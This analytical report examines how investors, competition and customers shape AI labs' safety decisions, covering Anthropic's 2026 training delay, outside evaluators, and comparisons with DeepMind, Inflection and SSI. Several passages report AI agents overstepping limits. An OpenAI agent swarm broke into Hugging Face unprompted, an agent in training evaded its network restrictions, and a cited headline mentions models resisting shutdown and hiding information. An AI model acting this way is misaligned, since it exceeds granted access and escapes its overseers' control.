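Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what the six-week delay cost. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. If two-thirds of that went to research and other internal work, as in the first half of the year, six weeks of this work used about $3 billion of compute. Most of the work continued during the delay because smaller experiments went ahead. According to Denain and Wu, final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If Anthropic's share was similar, the delay freed about $300 million of compute, some of which Anthropic could use for customers or safety research.

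Lost sales could cost much more. If the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks, then at the third quarter's growth rate of 45%, a quarter that would have brought in $24 billion would bring in nearly $4 billion less, a drop of about 16%. That estimate is high, because existing models would keep attracting customers during the delay. Anthropic's cash reserves could cover either loss, so in this case its capital made waiting easier.

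Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He reasoned that American labs are usually only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it.

The delay looks smaller compared with Anthropic's own speed. Researchers from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had recently reviewed the company's data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping to develop them. At that pace, a year that included six weeks without any progress would still bring almost 1.8 times as much improvement as a full year at the old pace.

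Anthropic also kept releasing products. On 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, it launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and reported improvements in coding and reasoning, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

Anthropic's stock rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day the delay was announced, after falling below its $83 offer price the week before. With about 13.3 billion shares outstanding, the rise added roughly $194 billion to the company's value. A Reuters report, cited in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), linked the early part of the rise to the news.

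One day's trading is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will object to any delay for safety, and buyers may have thought six weeks was too short to matter. Shareholders also have a commercial reason to want safe models. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raised the question of whether AI companies could scale at all.

### How much the outside evaluators can see

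In September Anthropic agreed to host outside evaluators with "employee-like access", and they had begun work by the end of November. Their job is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and how the finished models behave.

Hosting them probably costs little compared with a training delay. The main drawbacks are the staff time it takes and the risk that commercial secrets leak. OpenAI promised to do the same, so Anthropic didn't put itself at much of a disadvantage.

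Commercial secrecy has already limited evaluators' access. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the original promise excellent but says that evaluators at the labs don't get all the access an employee would, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's findings for commercial reasons. METR still published an unflattering estimate of how fast Anthropic was moving, so the evaluators aren't simply approving the company's own account.

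### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had started to speed up the development of better AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

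He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Studying them was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The current models were much more informative, so another year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Labs would host outside evaluators, then labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between labs were legally difficult and would need government support. He wanted labs to gain time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which they can do only if their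 competitors slow down too.

Governments were less receptive than Altman and Musk had been. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and a Chinese state newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Alberto also notes that some readers considered the essay a marketing ploy before the share sale. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also points to the tension between asking for slower progress and asking investors for more capital.

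The November delay answers part of that criticism, since Anthropic had already sold its shares and could have said nothing. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), alongside five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The limit would initially require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic's own experiment lasts 14 days, which Amodei admits is far less than he wants the law to require.

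He also wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, a claim Mowshowitz only partly accepts.

Others thought the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar wanted a ban on AI that people can't control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, argued that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight regardless of what Amodei writes. Diario TI adds that a bill drafted by the company, which became known in October, would have overridden state AI laws, while Amodei's November essay supported letting states pass stricter ones.

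### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic filed its public prospectus in October, between the two essays. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company kept to its September position that anything beyond hosting evaluators had to apply to the whole industry.

In September, Amodei wrote that labs should pursue AI that improves itself "very carefully, if at all". But by Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company can't keep up with its rivals without it.

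The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Anthropic could automate its research cautiously, and a law that forced every lab to wait would make this easier. A prospectus also has to warn buyers about anything that could seriously hurt the business, including falling behind competitors. Still, Anthropic has now told its owners that automating research, the activity Amodei most wants to slow, is essential to its survival. If its managers delay that work longer than competitors do, they will have to explain why they ignored their own warning.

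Anthropic described the same tension elsewhere in its filings. It said in a draft that its revenue depended on launching new models, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the public version that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. That would have been a reason to pause under the 2023 policy, but the prospectus lists it as a risk that investors accept when they buy the stock. Such risks fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages.

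### Which pressure matters most

Competition, the founders' beliefs, customer demand and investors' terms all give Anthropic reasons to scale, so a bigger model by itself is weak evidence of which of them mattered.

The founders' beliefs came before most of the money. Anthropic was already planning its Claude-Next model in April 2023, five months before Amazon promised to invest. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI could do enormous good, and he thinks labs can build it safely. He could hold these views at a lab funded by donations. But Anthropic presented the 2023 plan to investors, so the need for money may already have influenced how ambitious it was.

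Customers can pressure a lab to keep scaling as much as investors can. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and had no long-term contracts, so they could leave if another company offered a better model. Anthropic would face the same pressure from customers even if Amazon and Google owned no stake in it.

Investors' terms also include large minimum payments to suppliers and instalments tied to computing capacity. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases average about $8 billion every six weeks in the year from September 2026. Anthropic was still able to delay the training run because most of its machines were still serving paying customers or running other research. Keeping them in use that way would be harder if it stopped releasing better models for a year.

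OpenAI also paused despite enormous bills. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some later-stage training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got around its network restrictions, and OpenAI said it would pause other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It also held back a new model after it did poorly in safety tests. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing, but the Los Angeles Times reports that Altman signalled OpenAI wouldn't go ahead with one while safety risks were growing.

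OpenAI's largest investors include Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia. Three of those four also own part of Anthropic, so comparing the two labs doesn't isolate the effect of different kinds of investor. Their pauses differ most clearly in what preceded them. OpenAI stopped after serious accidents that outsiders knew about. Anthropic's summer pauses also followed security incidents, though less severe ones, and only its November delay came without a particular incident. Accidents seem to be a better explanation than investors for when labs pause.

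Meta has kept building larger models even though it has no cloud company to satisfy and doesn't depend on the next funding round. It pays for its AI with its advertising profits, and Mark Zuckerberg controls its shareholder votes. In September, ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported that Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

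A company evidently doesn't need money from strategic investors to join the AI race, since Meta joined without it. But Meta wasn't founded to make AI safe, so its behaviour can't show whether a safety-focused lab with its own profits would be more cautious than Anthropic.

Anthropic's finances offer another rough test. If a need for money led it to drop the pledge, it should have become more willing to wait once it had plenty. It dropped the pledge in February, raised another $65 billion in May, paused some training that summer, and delayed more in November. That order fits the idea that investors have less influence over a rich lab. However, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, before the May round, and the July accidents alone could explain the later pauses.

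Internal records of Anthropic's February decision to drop its pledge would be much better evidence. They might show whether anyone calculated what a pause would cost, asked how it would affect a funding round or discussed it with Amazon or Google. Musk's lawsuit produced such records about OpenAI, including the notes that linked $100 million in revenue to Microsoft's next investment, but none about Anthropic's decision are public. The internal documents that the UK's competition authority read in 2024 don't help because they predate the decision by more than a year.

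A binding speed limit for every lab would also help separate the explanations, because a lab that waited would no longer fall behind its competitors. If Anthropic or its investors then lobbied for exemptions, competition would be a poor explanation. The outside evaluators could check sooner, for example, whether Anthropic shortens safety tests when a release date or an investor's payment approaches. They would need to see its commercial plans, and Anthropic has so far been most reluctant to share commercially sensitive information.

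On the present evidence, competition best explains why Anthropic dropped its pledge. The company's argument depends on it, and Meta is scaling without strategic investors. There is a stronger case that investors influence how long a lab can wait. Each announced delay at Anthropic and OpenAI has lasted only weeks, which a company with more than $100 billion can easily afford. A year-long pause would be harder to sustain, because Anthropic would still owe its suppliers tens of billions of dollars while its customers could move to newer models elsewhere.

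## Labs that took other routes: DeepMind, Inflection and Safe Superintelligence

Anthropic sold large stakes to its suppliers but gave them no say in electing its board. Other labs funded their research differently. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014. Inflection AI took money from Microsoft and Nvidia in 2023, and Microsoft hired most of its staff a year later. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised billions of dollars since 2024 without selling a product. Comparing these labs with Anthropic helps distinguish the pressures minority investors create from those any lab near the frontier would face.

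### Why DeepMind sold itself

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Its early investors included Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn also advised the company and later led Anthropic's first funding round. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $400 million, according to the news site Sifted, though other reports put the price as high as $650 million. Facebook had also discussed buying it, but reportedly ended the talks in 2013.

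DeepMind wanted to do years of research that might never produce anything to sell. According to Sifted, being acquired by Google gave it access to Google's money and hardware, and the freedom to study subjects as varied as robotics, safety and protein folding. Andrej Karpathy estimated that DeepMind spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute. At that rate, it would have spent an amount equal to its $400 million purchase price in about 19 months. A lab with few products would have had to raise money from investors constantly to cover such costs.

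In return, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Mowshowitz writes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* that Hassabis also made the sale conditional on Google not using the technology for the kind of military work it has since accepted. Facebook's interest probably made Google more willing to consider these requests. But after the sale, the founders worked for Google and had no shares or votes left to use as leverage if it broke its promises.

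### The failed bid for independence

DeepMind's managers spent years trying to regain some of that control. They believed no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Ajay Pal Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report on what they proposed. One option was a partial spin-out, which would have made DeepMind a separate company partly owned by Google. Another was a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use.

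Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Those executives work for the company that would profit from the projects they review. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, can't own shares in the company they oversee.

Fudzilla presumes that Google wanted to keep control of the technology. That seems likely, since Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI key to the company's future and Alphabet had invested billions of dollars in it. DeepMind had little to bargain with. Its researchers could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's later did, but they would have needed another company to supply computing power.

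### What DeepMind gained and lost

For nine years, full ownership seems to have protected DeepMind from commercial pressure fairly well. Unlike OpenAI in 2022, it didn't have to reach a revenue target to get its next investment. In 2021 it set up a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, to use its protein research to find drugs.

The protection lasted only as long as Google was willing to provide it. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. Sifted links the merger to Google's realisation that it was racing Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. DeepMind had avoided the pressure of raising money from investors, but Google's ownership still exposed it to competition.

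A 2026 dispute over military work shows more clearly what DeepMind gave up. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind and described trying to stop Google from signing an agreement with the US military. According to Mowshowitz, the agreement lets the government use Google's models for essentially whatever it wants, including autonomous weapons. He calls the story "a cautionary tale" because of the condition Hassabis had attached to the sale.

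Anthropic refused certain military uses of its models, even though Google owned part of it. Google could make that decision for DeepMind, which it owned completely, but not for Anthropic. This is good evidence that minority ownership left Anthropic with a freedom that DeepMind lacked. It isn't conclusive, because the 2014 contract isn't public and Hassabis may have changed his mind about military work. Google also had its own relationship with the government to consider.

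Hassabis kept his public influence after selling DeepMind to Google. In 2026 he called for a US standards body to govern every company that produces a frontier model, comparing it to FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. He can argue for this from inside Google without being able to promise that Google will behave as he recommends.

### How Microsoft emptied Inflection

Suleyman left Google and founded Inflection in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, who was also on Microsoft's board. Like Anthropic, Inflection was a public benefit corporation, but it's a weaker example of a safety-focused developer because it described itself as a consumer products company and its stated aim was "creating personal AI for everyone".

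In 2023 Inflection raised about $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and Microsoft also gave it a line of credit. That May it released Pi, a free chatbot that it had trained to be a sympathetic companion. Ten months later, on 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several of Inflection's employees. The UK's competition authority later established that this meant almost the whole team. Its decision, the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), describes what else the two companies agreed:

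- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology.
- Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment in return for giving up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how it could spend the money.
- Some of the staff who had moved to Microsoft would give Inflection technical help for a while.

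The published decision leaves out the sums. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* values the deal at $650 million, half of what Inflection had raised the year before.

Microsoft told the CMA that it hadn't wanted to buy Inflection, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi's customers or brand. The CMA still treated the deal as a merger. It considered the people who could build the next model to be the core of the business, because AI models go out of date quickly. With those people and the licence, Microsoft could continue Inflection's plans without owning the company.

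Four months earlier, Microsoft had been ready to spend about $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff. Inflection's team was much cheaper, partly because the company was smaller and partly because its shares were worth far less. A successful lab has some protection against this kind of deal because its employees have more to lose by leaving.

Inflection's legal form gave it no such protection. A public benefit corporation can't stop its employees from accepting better offers.

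### Capital, customers or the offer

Inflection's clearest problem was that few people used Pi. In February 2024, Pi ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by visits from the UK, with less than 5% of the total, far behind the ninth. Pi's share stayed flat between January and April while many competitors grew. These figures exclude people who used Pi through an app, but they are consistent with the other evidence the CMA gathered. Competitors generally saw Inflection as a minor company, if they knew of it at all.

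Pi's technology doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Its underlying model did about as well as many competitors' models on standard tests, and it cost less to train and run than some of the leading ones. Inflection had hoped that Pi's emotional intelligence would make it stand out, but several competitors thought their own or other chatbots already had it. Inflection had also begun to offer its models to businesses, but the potential customers who spoke to the CMA had found no reason to choose them over models from more established suppliers.

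Without more customers, Inflection would eventually have run short of money. If a million people had used Pi and one in twenty had paid $20 a month, subscriptions would have brought in $12 million a year. A leading training run already cost tens of millions, and the research behind it cost far more. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's future models. Microsoft had an interest in making Inflection look weak, since a merger with a weak competitor is easier to defend, but the user numbers support its claim.

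There is less evidence that Inflection had already run out of money. Companies defending a merger can argue that the smaller one would have failed without it, but nobody did so here, and the CMA compared the deal with a future in which Inflection carried on as before. Microsoft may not have needed the argument, because Pi was too small to matter to competition. Still, a company that had raised $1.3 billion within the past year probably had time to try something else.

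Inflection considered concentrating on business customers, but its leaders instead accepted an offer that let the team keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's resources. After they left, the company turned to business customers under a new chief executive. Suleyman's own reasons are only partly known because the CMA removed much of the testimony about what he wanted.

The shortage of customers best explains why Inflection couldn't continue as it was, and Microsoft's offer explains when the team left and where it went. A pension fund with the same shares couldn't have made that offer, because it has no AI division for the staff to join. The risk that an investor will hire away a lab's staff is therefore specific to strategic investors, and limits on voting rights don't reduce it.

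Anthropic started 2023 in a similar position, as a public benefit corporation with large technology companies among its investors and very few sales. But it found business customers, and its sales grew more than a hundredfold in two years. A lab with this kind of investor can become a serious competitor or end up as a source of staff, depending largely on whether anyone buys its products.

### SSI and the promise of no products

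Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Sam Altman in 2023, left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning AI that is more capable than people at a wide range of tasks. It planned to release nothing until it had built one, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.

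A lab like Safe Superintelligence (SSI) doesn't have to release a model every few months to keep customers. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the company, quotes SSI's phrase for this, "scale in peace". In early 2025 SSI had only about 20 employees, and it asked job candidates to put their phones in a signal-blocking cage before they entered the office.

Investors have put a total of $8 billion into Safe Superintelligence (SSI), according to figures from The Economist cited by Akshita Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

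| Date | Main investors reported | Amount | Reported value of SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2024 | Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | Greenoaks Capital | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | Nvidia | about $5 billion | not disclosed |

The amount Nvidia invested in SSI is uncertain because neither company published it. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* cites a source who said only that it was several billion dollars. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion, which would make Nvidia's part smaller.

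Alphabet is also an investor, and SSI had been using Google's AI chips, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). SSI has taken minority investments from two of the companies that funded Anthropic, and both supply SSI with computing. SSI differs from Anthropic mainly in having no customers. The terms of the investments aren't public, so SSI may also have promised to buy a minimum amount of computing.

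### Why SSI needed Nvidia

Sutskever has argued that AI needs new ideas more than bigger computers. In a November 2025 interview, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought more data and chips would still help but would no longer produce the same leaps, so AI was returning to an age of research. If he was right, a small lab with good ideas could compete with much richer ones.

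SSI still needed far more computing power. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that the company expects to have ten times as much within 12 months and will get access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. Sutskever explained that SSI now had research worth scaling. He had made a similar argument at OpenAI in 2017, when he asked for thousands more chips. A lab can apparently develop an idea cheaply but has to pay much more to test it in a large model.

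Before agreeing to invest in SSI, Nvidia received what the announcement called rare access to SSI's secret research. The two companies will also work together to improve Nvidia's chips. Nvidia supplies most of SSI's competitors and owns part of several, so SSI has to trust it not to share what it learned.

Even $8 billion would not fund a frontier lab for long. Anthropic spent more than that on compute in the first half of 2026 alone. If SSI wants to train models on a similar scale, it will soon need revenue or much larger investments.

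### Whether SSI avoided commercial pressure or postponed it

SSI can probably stop work more cheaply than Anthropic. If its researchers found a serious danger and paused for six months, the company would lose no customers and miss no sales forecasts. It would still have to pay its staff, and perhaps for computers it had reserved, but those costs are small compared with what Anthropic owes its suppliers.

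However, SSI has no revenue, so it depends on its investors. If they stopped funding it, SSI would have only its remaining cash, whereas Anthropic could turn down a payment from Amazon and live on its sales and savings. Investors who bought SSI shares at a valuation of $32 billion also expect to sell them for more. To make five times their money, they need SSI to be worth $160 billion, which is hard to imagine unless it eventually sells something very valuable or another company buys it.

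By August 2026, Globes had reported that investors were pressing SSI for a product. Gavin Baker, who runs an investment firm, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, then wrote that he had been given access to the most important new model of the year. He didn't name it, but 机器之心 and others took him to mean SSI's.

SSI doesn't appear to have released a model by the end of 2026. It may have kept its promise, missed a deadline or never had the plan people attributed to it. If it does release a model before it reaches superintelligence, the reason might be that outside testing would make its later systems safer, and not necessarily investor pressure. But if it started charging for a model well short of superintelligence, it would be much closer to the business its founders had wanted to avoid.

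On this evidence, SSI has postponed commercial pressure, though nobody knows yet for how long. Two years without product deadlines is still an achievement. SSI had published no research by August 2026, so it's impossible to tell whether that time has made AI any safer. SSI also gives up much of the influence that Anthropic cites as a reason to be at the frontier, because other labs can't copy safety methods that SSI hasn't published.

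SSI may also be hard to imitate. Sutskever helped develop the technology behind ChatGPT, and investors were largely paying for his reputation. According to Singh, 29 new research-led labs raised a total of $23 billion over two years, so SSI's $8 billion is about a third of that. Fewer than 35% of these labs had a commercial product. Investors will evidently fund research without sales, but they have given most labs far less than SSI.

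### Safety research without a frontier model

Some researchers avoid the problem by not building frontier models. Conjecture, an alignment startup, has studied a design that would limit what an AI system can do and make it reason in ways that people can follow. The non-profit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence works on safety mechanisms whose guarantees experts could check before anyone uses a system. Researchers can do much of this work with theory and small models.

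A research institute would also cost far less. With 100 researchers, at a generous $500,000 each for pay and equipment, it would cost $50 million a year. Donors gave OpenAI more than that in its early years, and $50 million is about half a percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in six months.

Evaluators need access to unreleased models. Money alone can't buy that access, and they get it mostly by invitation. Anthropic let evaluators start working inside the company in autumn 2026, though it kept some commercial information from them. OpenAI followed in November with evaluators whom Mowshowitz describes in *AI #195* as "somewhat embedded". Two weeks later, in *AI #197*, he still said only that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of the arrangement.

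An evaluator doesn't sell the model, so it gains nothing from an early release. But a lab that dislikes its findings can refuse to invite it back, which gives the evaluator a reason to be careful about what it publishes. The evaluator also can't delay a release. Laws that guaranteed access would solve the first problem, and a regulator with the power to stop a release could deal with the second. Until then, outside researchers depend on the cooperation of labs that others fund.

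### How far the comparison goes

These labs differ from Anthropic in much more than funding. DeepMind sold itself when leading research was relatively cheap. Inflection was trying to win consumers from ChatGPT, and SSI raised its money when investors were unusually eager to back famous researchers. With so few cases, the founders' abilities or luck could explain much of what happened.

The three cases also don't show what happens when a lab has no strategic investors, since Inflection and SSI both had them and DeepMind's sole owner was one. They are more useful for testing particular claims. DeepMind's experience contradicts the idea that a lab can sell itself and rely on promises to keep its independence. Inflection shows that $1.3 billion and a public purpose aren't enough to keep a lab together when few people use its product. SSI shows that investors don't always demand early sales, at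 least from a lab with a famous founder in its first two years.

None of this shows whether Anthropic would have built safer models with different funding. The most useful comparison would be a lab that stayed at the frontier for several years on donations or public funds, without answering to an owner or selling anything. OpenAI gave up on that plan in 2019, and DeepMind, Inflection and SSI all relied on investors from the start.

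## How commentators weigh capital against control

Commentators disagree about how much good a lab like Anthropic does, how much it worsens the AI race and how likely it is to drift from its safety mission. They have to estimate all three because there is no donor-funded frontier lab for comparison.

### A break-even calculation

A calculation with invented numbers helps show where commentators disagree. Suppose a safety-focused lab lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points through its research and its influence on others (the benefit, b), but raises it by 1 point by being one more competitor (the harm, a). Suppose also that there is a probability q that investors or commercial pressure will make the lab give up whatever produced the benefit. The harm remains even then, because the lab keeps building models.

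On average, the lab lowers the risk only if (1 − q)b is greater than a, where q is the chance that the lab loses its benefit. If b is 2 and a is 1, the break-even q is 50%. The lab then lowers the risk by 0.4 points if q is 30% and raises it by the same amount if q is 70%. If a were 1.5, the break-even q would fall to 25%. If a were larger than b, the lab would raise the risk even with perfect governance.

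The formula assumes that the lab keeps or loses all of the benefit, but a lab can't take back research it has published. If 1 of the 2 points came from findings that other labs already used, this lab would break even at worst, however badly its investors behaved. It could much more easily lose its willingness to delay a release or support a strict law. Investors' power therefore matters more to people who value the lab for its restraint than to those who value it for its research.

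### How much good a careful lab does

The Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 and defends the company thinks b is large. He considered Anthropic an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and still does. He also thinks its safety research is important, which the company's harshest critics deny.

Another supporter argues that if everyone who worries about AI risk refuses to work at leading labs, the people who worry least will build the most powerful models. He thinks this would be the main effect of a boycott, larger than any delay in progress, and he asks how long the delay would have to be to make a boycott worthwhile.

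Amodei's claim that another year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk supports the other side's argument. If that time matters so much now, a lab that made today's models arrive a year earlier also took away a year of research time.

A critic who calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" finds no safety result from the company important enough to justify the speed-up in AI development he blames on them. He also argues that any company selling chatbots would have trained them to behave, because customers and governments would have insisted on it. Microsoft did more of this work after Bing's chatbot embarrassed it.

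*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives this last argument some support. In its economic model, several competing companies use one provider's AI. They could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Mistakes lose the companies money and damage their reputations. Competition generally makes them spend more on preventing mistakes than would maximise their combined profit. The provider may spend too little, because it receives only part of the gain from making its AI safer.

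Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. His result suggests that customers will pay for much of the work on everyday errors whether or not a lab was founded for safety, so a safety-focused lab's distinctive contribution has to come from problems that customers won't pay to solve.

### Whether the lab makes the race worse

Jaan Tallinn thinks other investors would have replaced him, so he puts little weight on the effect of his own investments on AI development. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. This is partly a hedge, because if AI advances quickly, his shares rise in value when he thinks safety research most needs his donations.

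This argument defends an investor better than a founder. If there was a 90% chance, again an invented number, that someone else would have provided the same money, Tallinn's investment would be responsible for only a tenth of the lab's effect on risk, good or bad, while his donations would be almost entirely his own contribution. The founders couldn't use the same argument unless another team would have built a similar lab.

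Tallinn concedes one criticism based on functional decision theory, which holds that a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If all investors who worry about AI risk invest on the assumption that someone else would otherwise provide the money, together they may fund a lab that would have struggled without them. Wei Dai declined to invest so as not to signal approval, but he doesn't rely on this argument because he suspects that people reason too differently for one person's choice to be much evidence of another's.

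Approval from people known for worrying about AI may have mattered more than their money. Tallinn thinks it plausible, though unclear, that investors like him helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, has advertised jobs at the company, mostly safety-related ones. The critic of the "moderate accelerationists" says people hired for safety can still end up improving products.

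He thinks the confusion did more damage than the hiring. If Meta had led the rush to larger models, people worried about AI would have known whom to oppose, but respected safety researchers led it, so many couldn't tell whether to help or object. He sees an earlier example in a $30 million grant to OpenAI, recommended by Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism. In the critic's view, the grant kept OpenAI going after Musk left and made it respectable to sceptical researchers.

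Karnofsky also advised Dustin Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, so he knew the company well but was not a neutral judge of it.

Safety-minded people gave labs credibility, but it is harder to show that the labs would have grown more slowly without it. By 2023, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had commercial reasons to invest that didn't depend on anyone's approval.

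### How adding a team changes the danger

Economists and AI researchers have tried to use formal models to estimate the effect of competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

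Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, so the loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that value is more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

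The formulas for this and two other cases give the following chances of disaster at maximum enmity. Abandoning all precautions is worth as much as half the range of capability when µ is 2, but only a tenth when µ is 10.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
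| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. Information usually increases the danger too, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop its precautions.

Every team in this model has the same preferences, so none is a safety-focused lab. The model therefore bears on a but not directly on b. It could still represent a lab's influence as a change in enmity. With µ at 2 and no information, a third team raises the risk from zero to 33%. If its arrival also halved the enmity among all the teams, the risk would fall back to zero. Amodei hopes for roughly this effect from a race to the top, but Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a dispute, which was unlikely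 to reduce enmity.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

They find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on how dangerous AGI is when it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold. An argument that a lab needs billions to be safe is therefore incomplete unless it considers how many others are racing.

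### Why one lab's restraint achieves little

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a race in which a catastrophe would wipe out every lab's profits. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but considers only its own share of the damage. With these numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

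On these figures, a third lab adds 22 points of risk, a fourth adds 6 and a fifth adds nothing, because the labs are already putting as much computing as they can into making models more capable. A safety-focused lab could therefore do much more harm by entering a two-lab race than by joining a crowded one. The calculation assumes that the new lab races like the others and that no other lab would have entered in its place.

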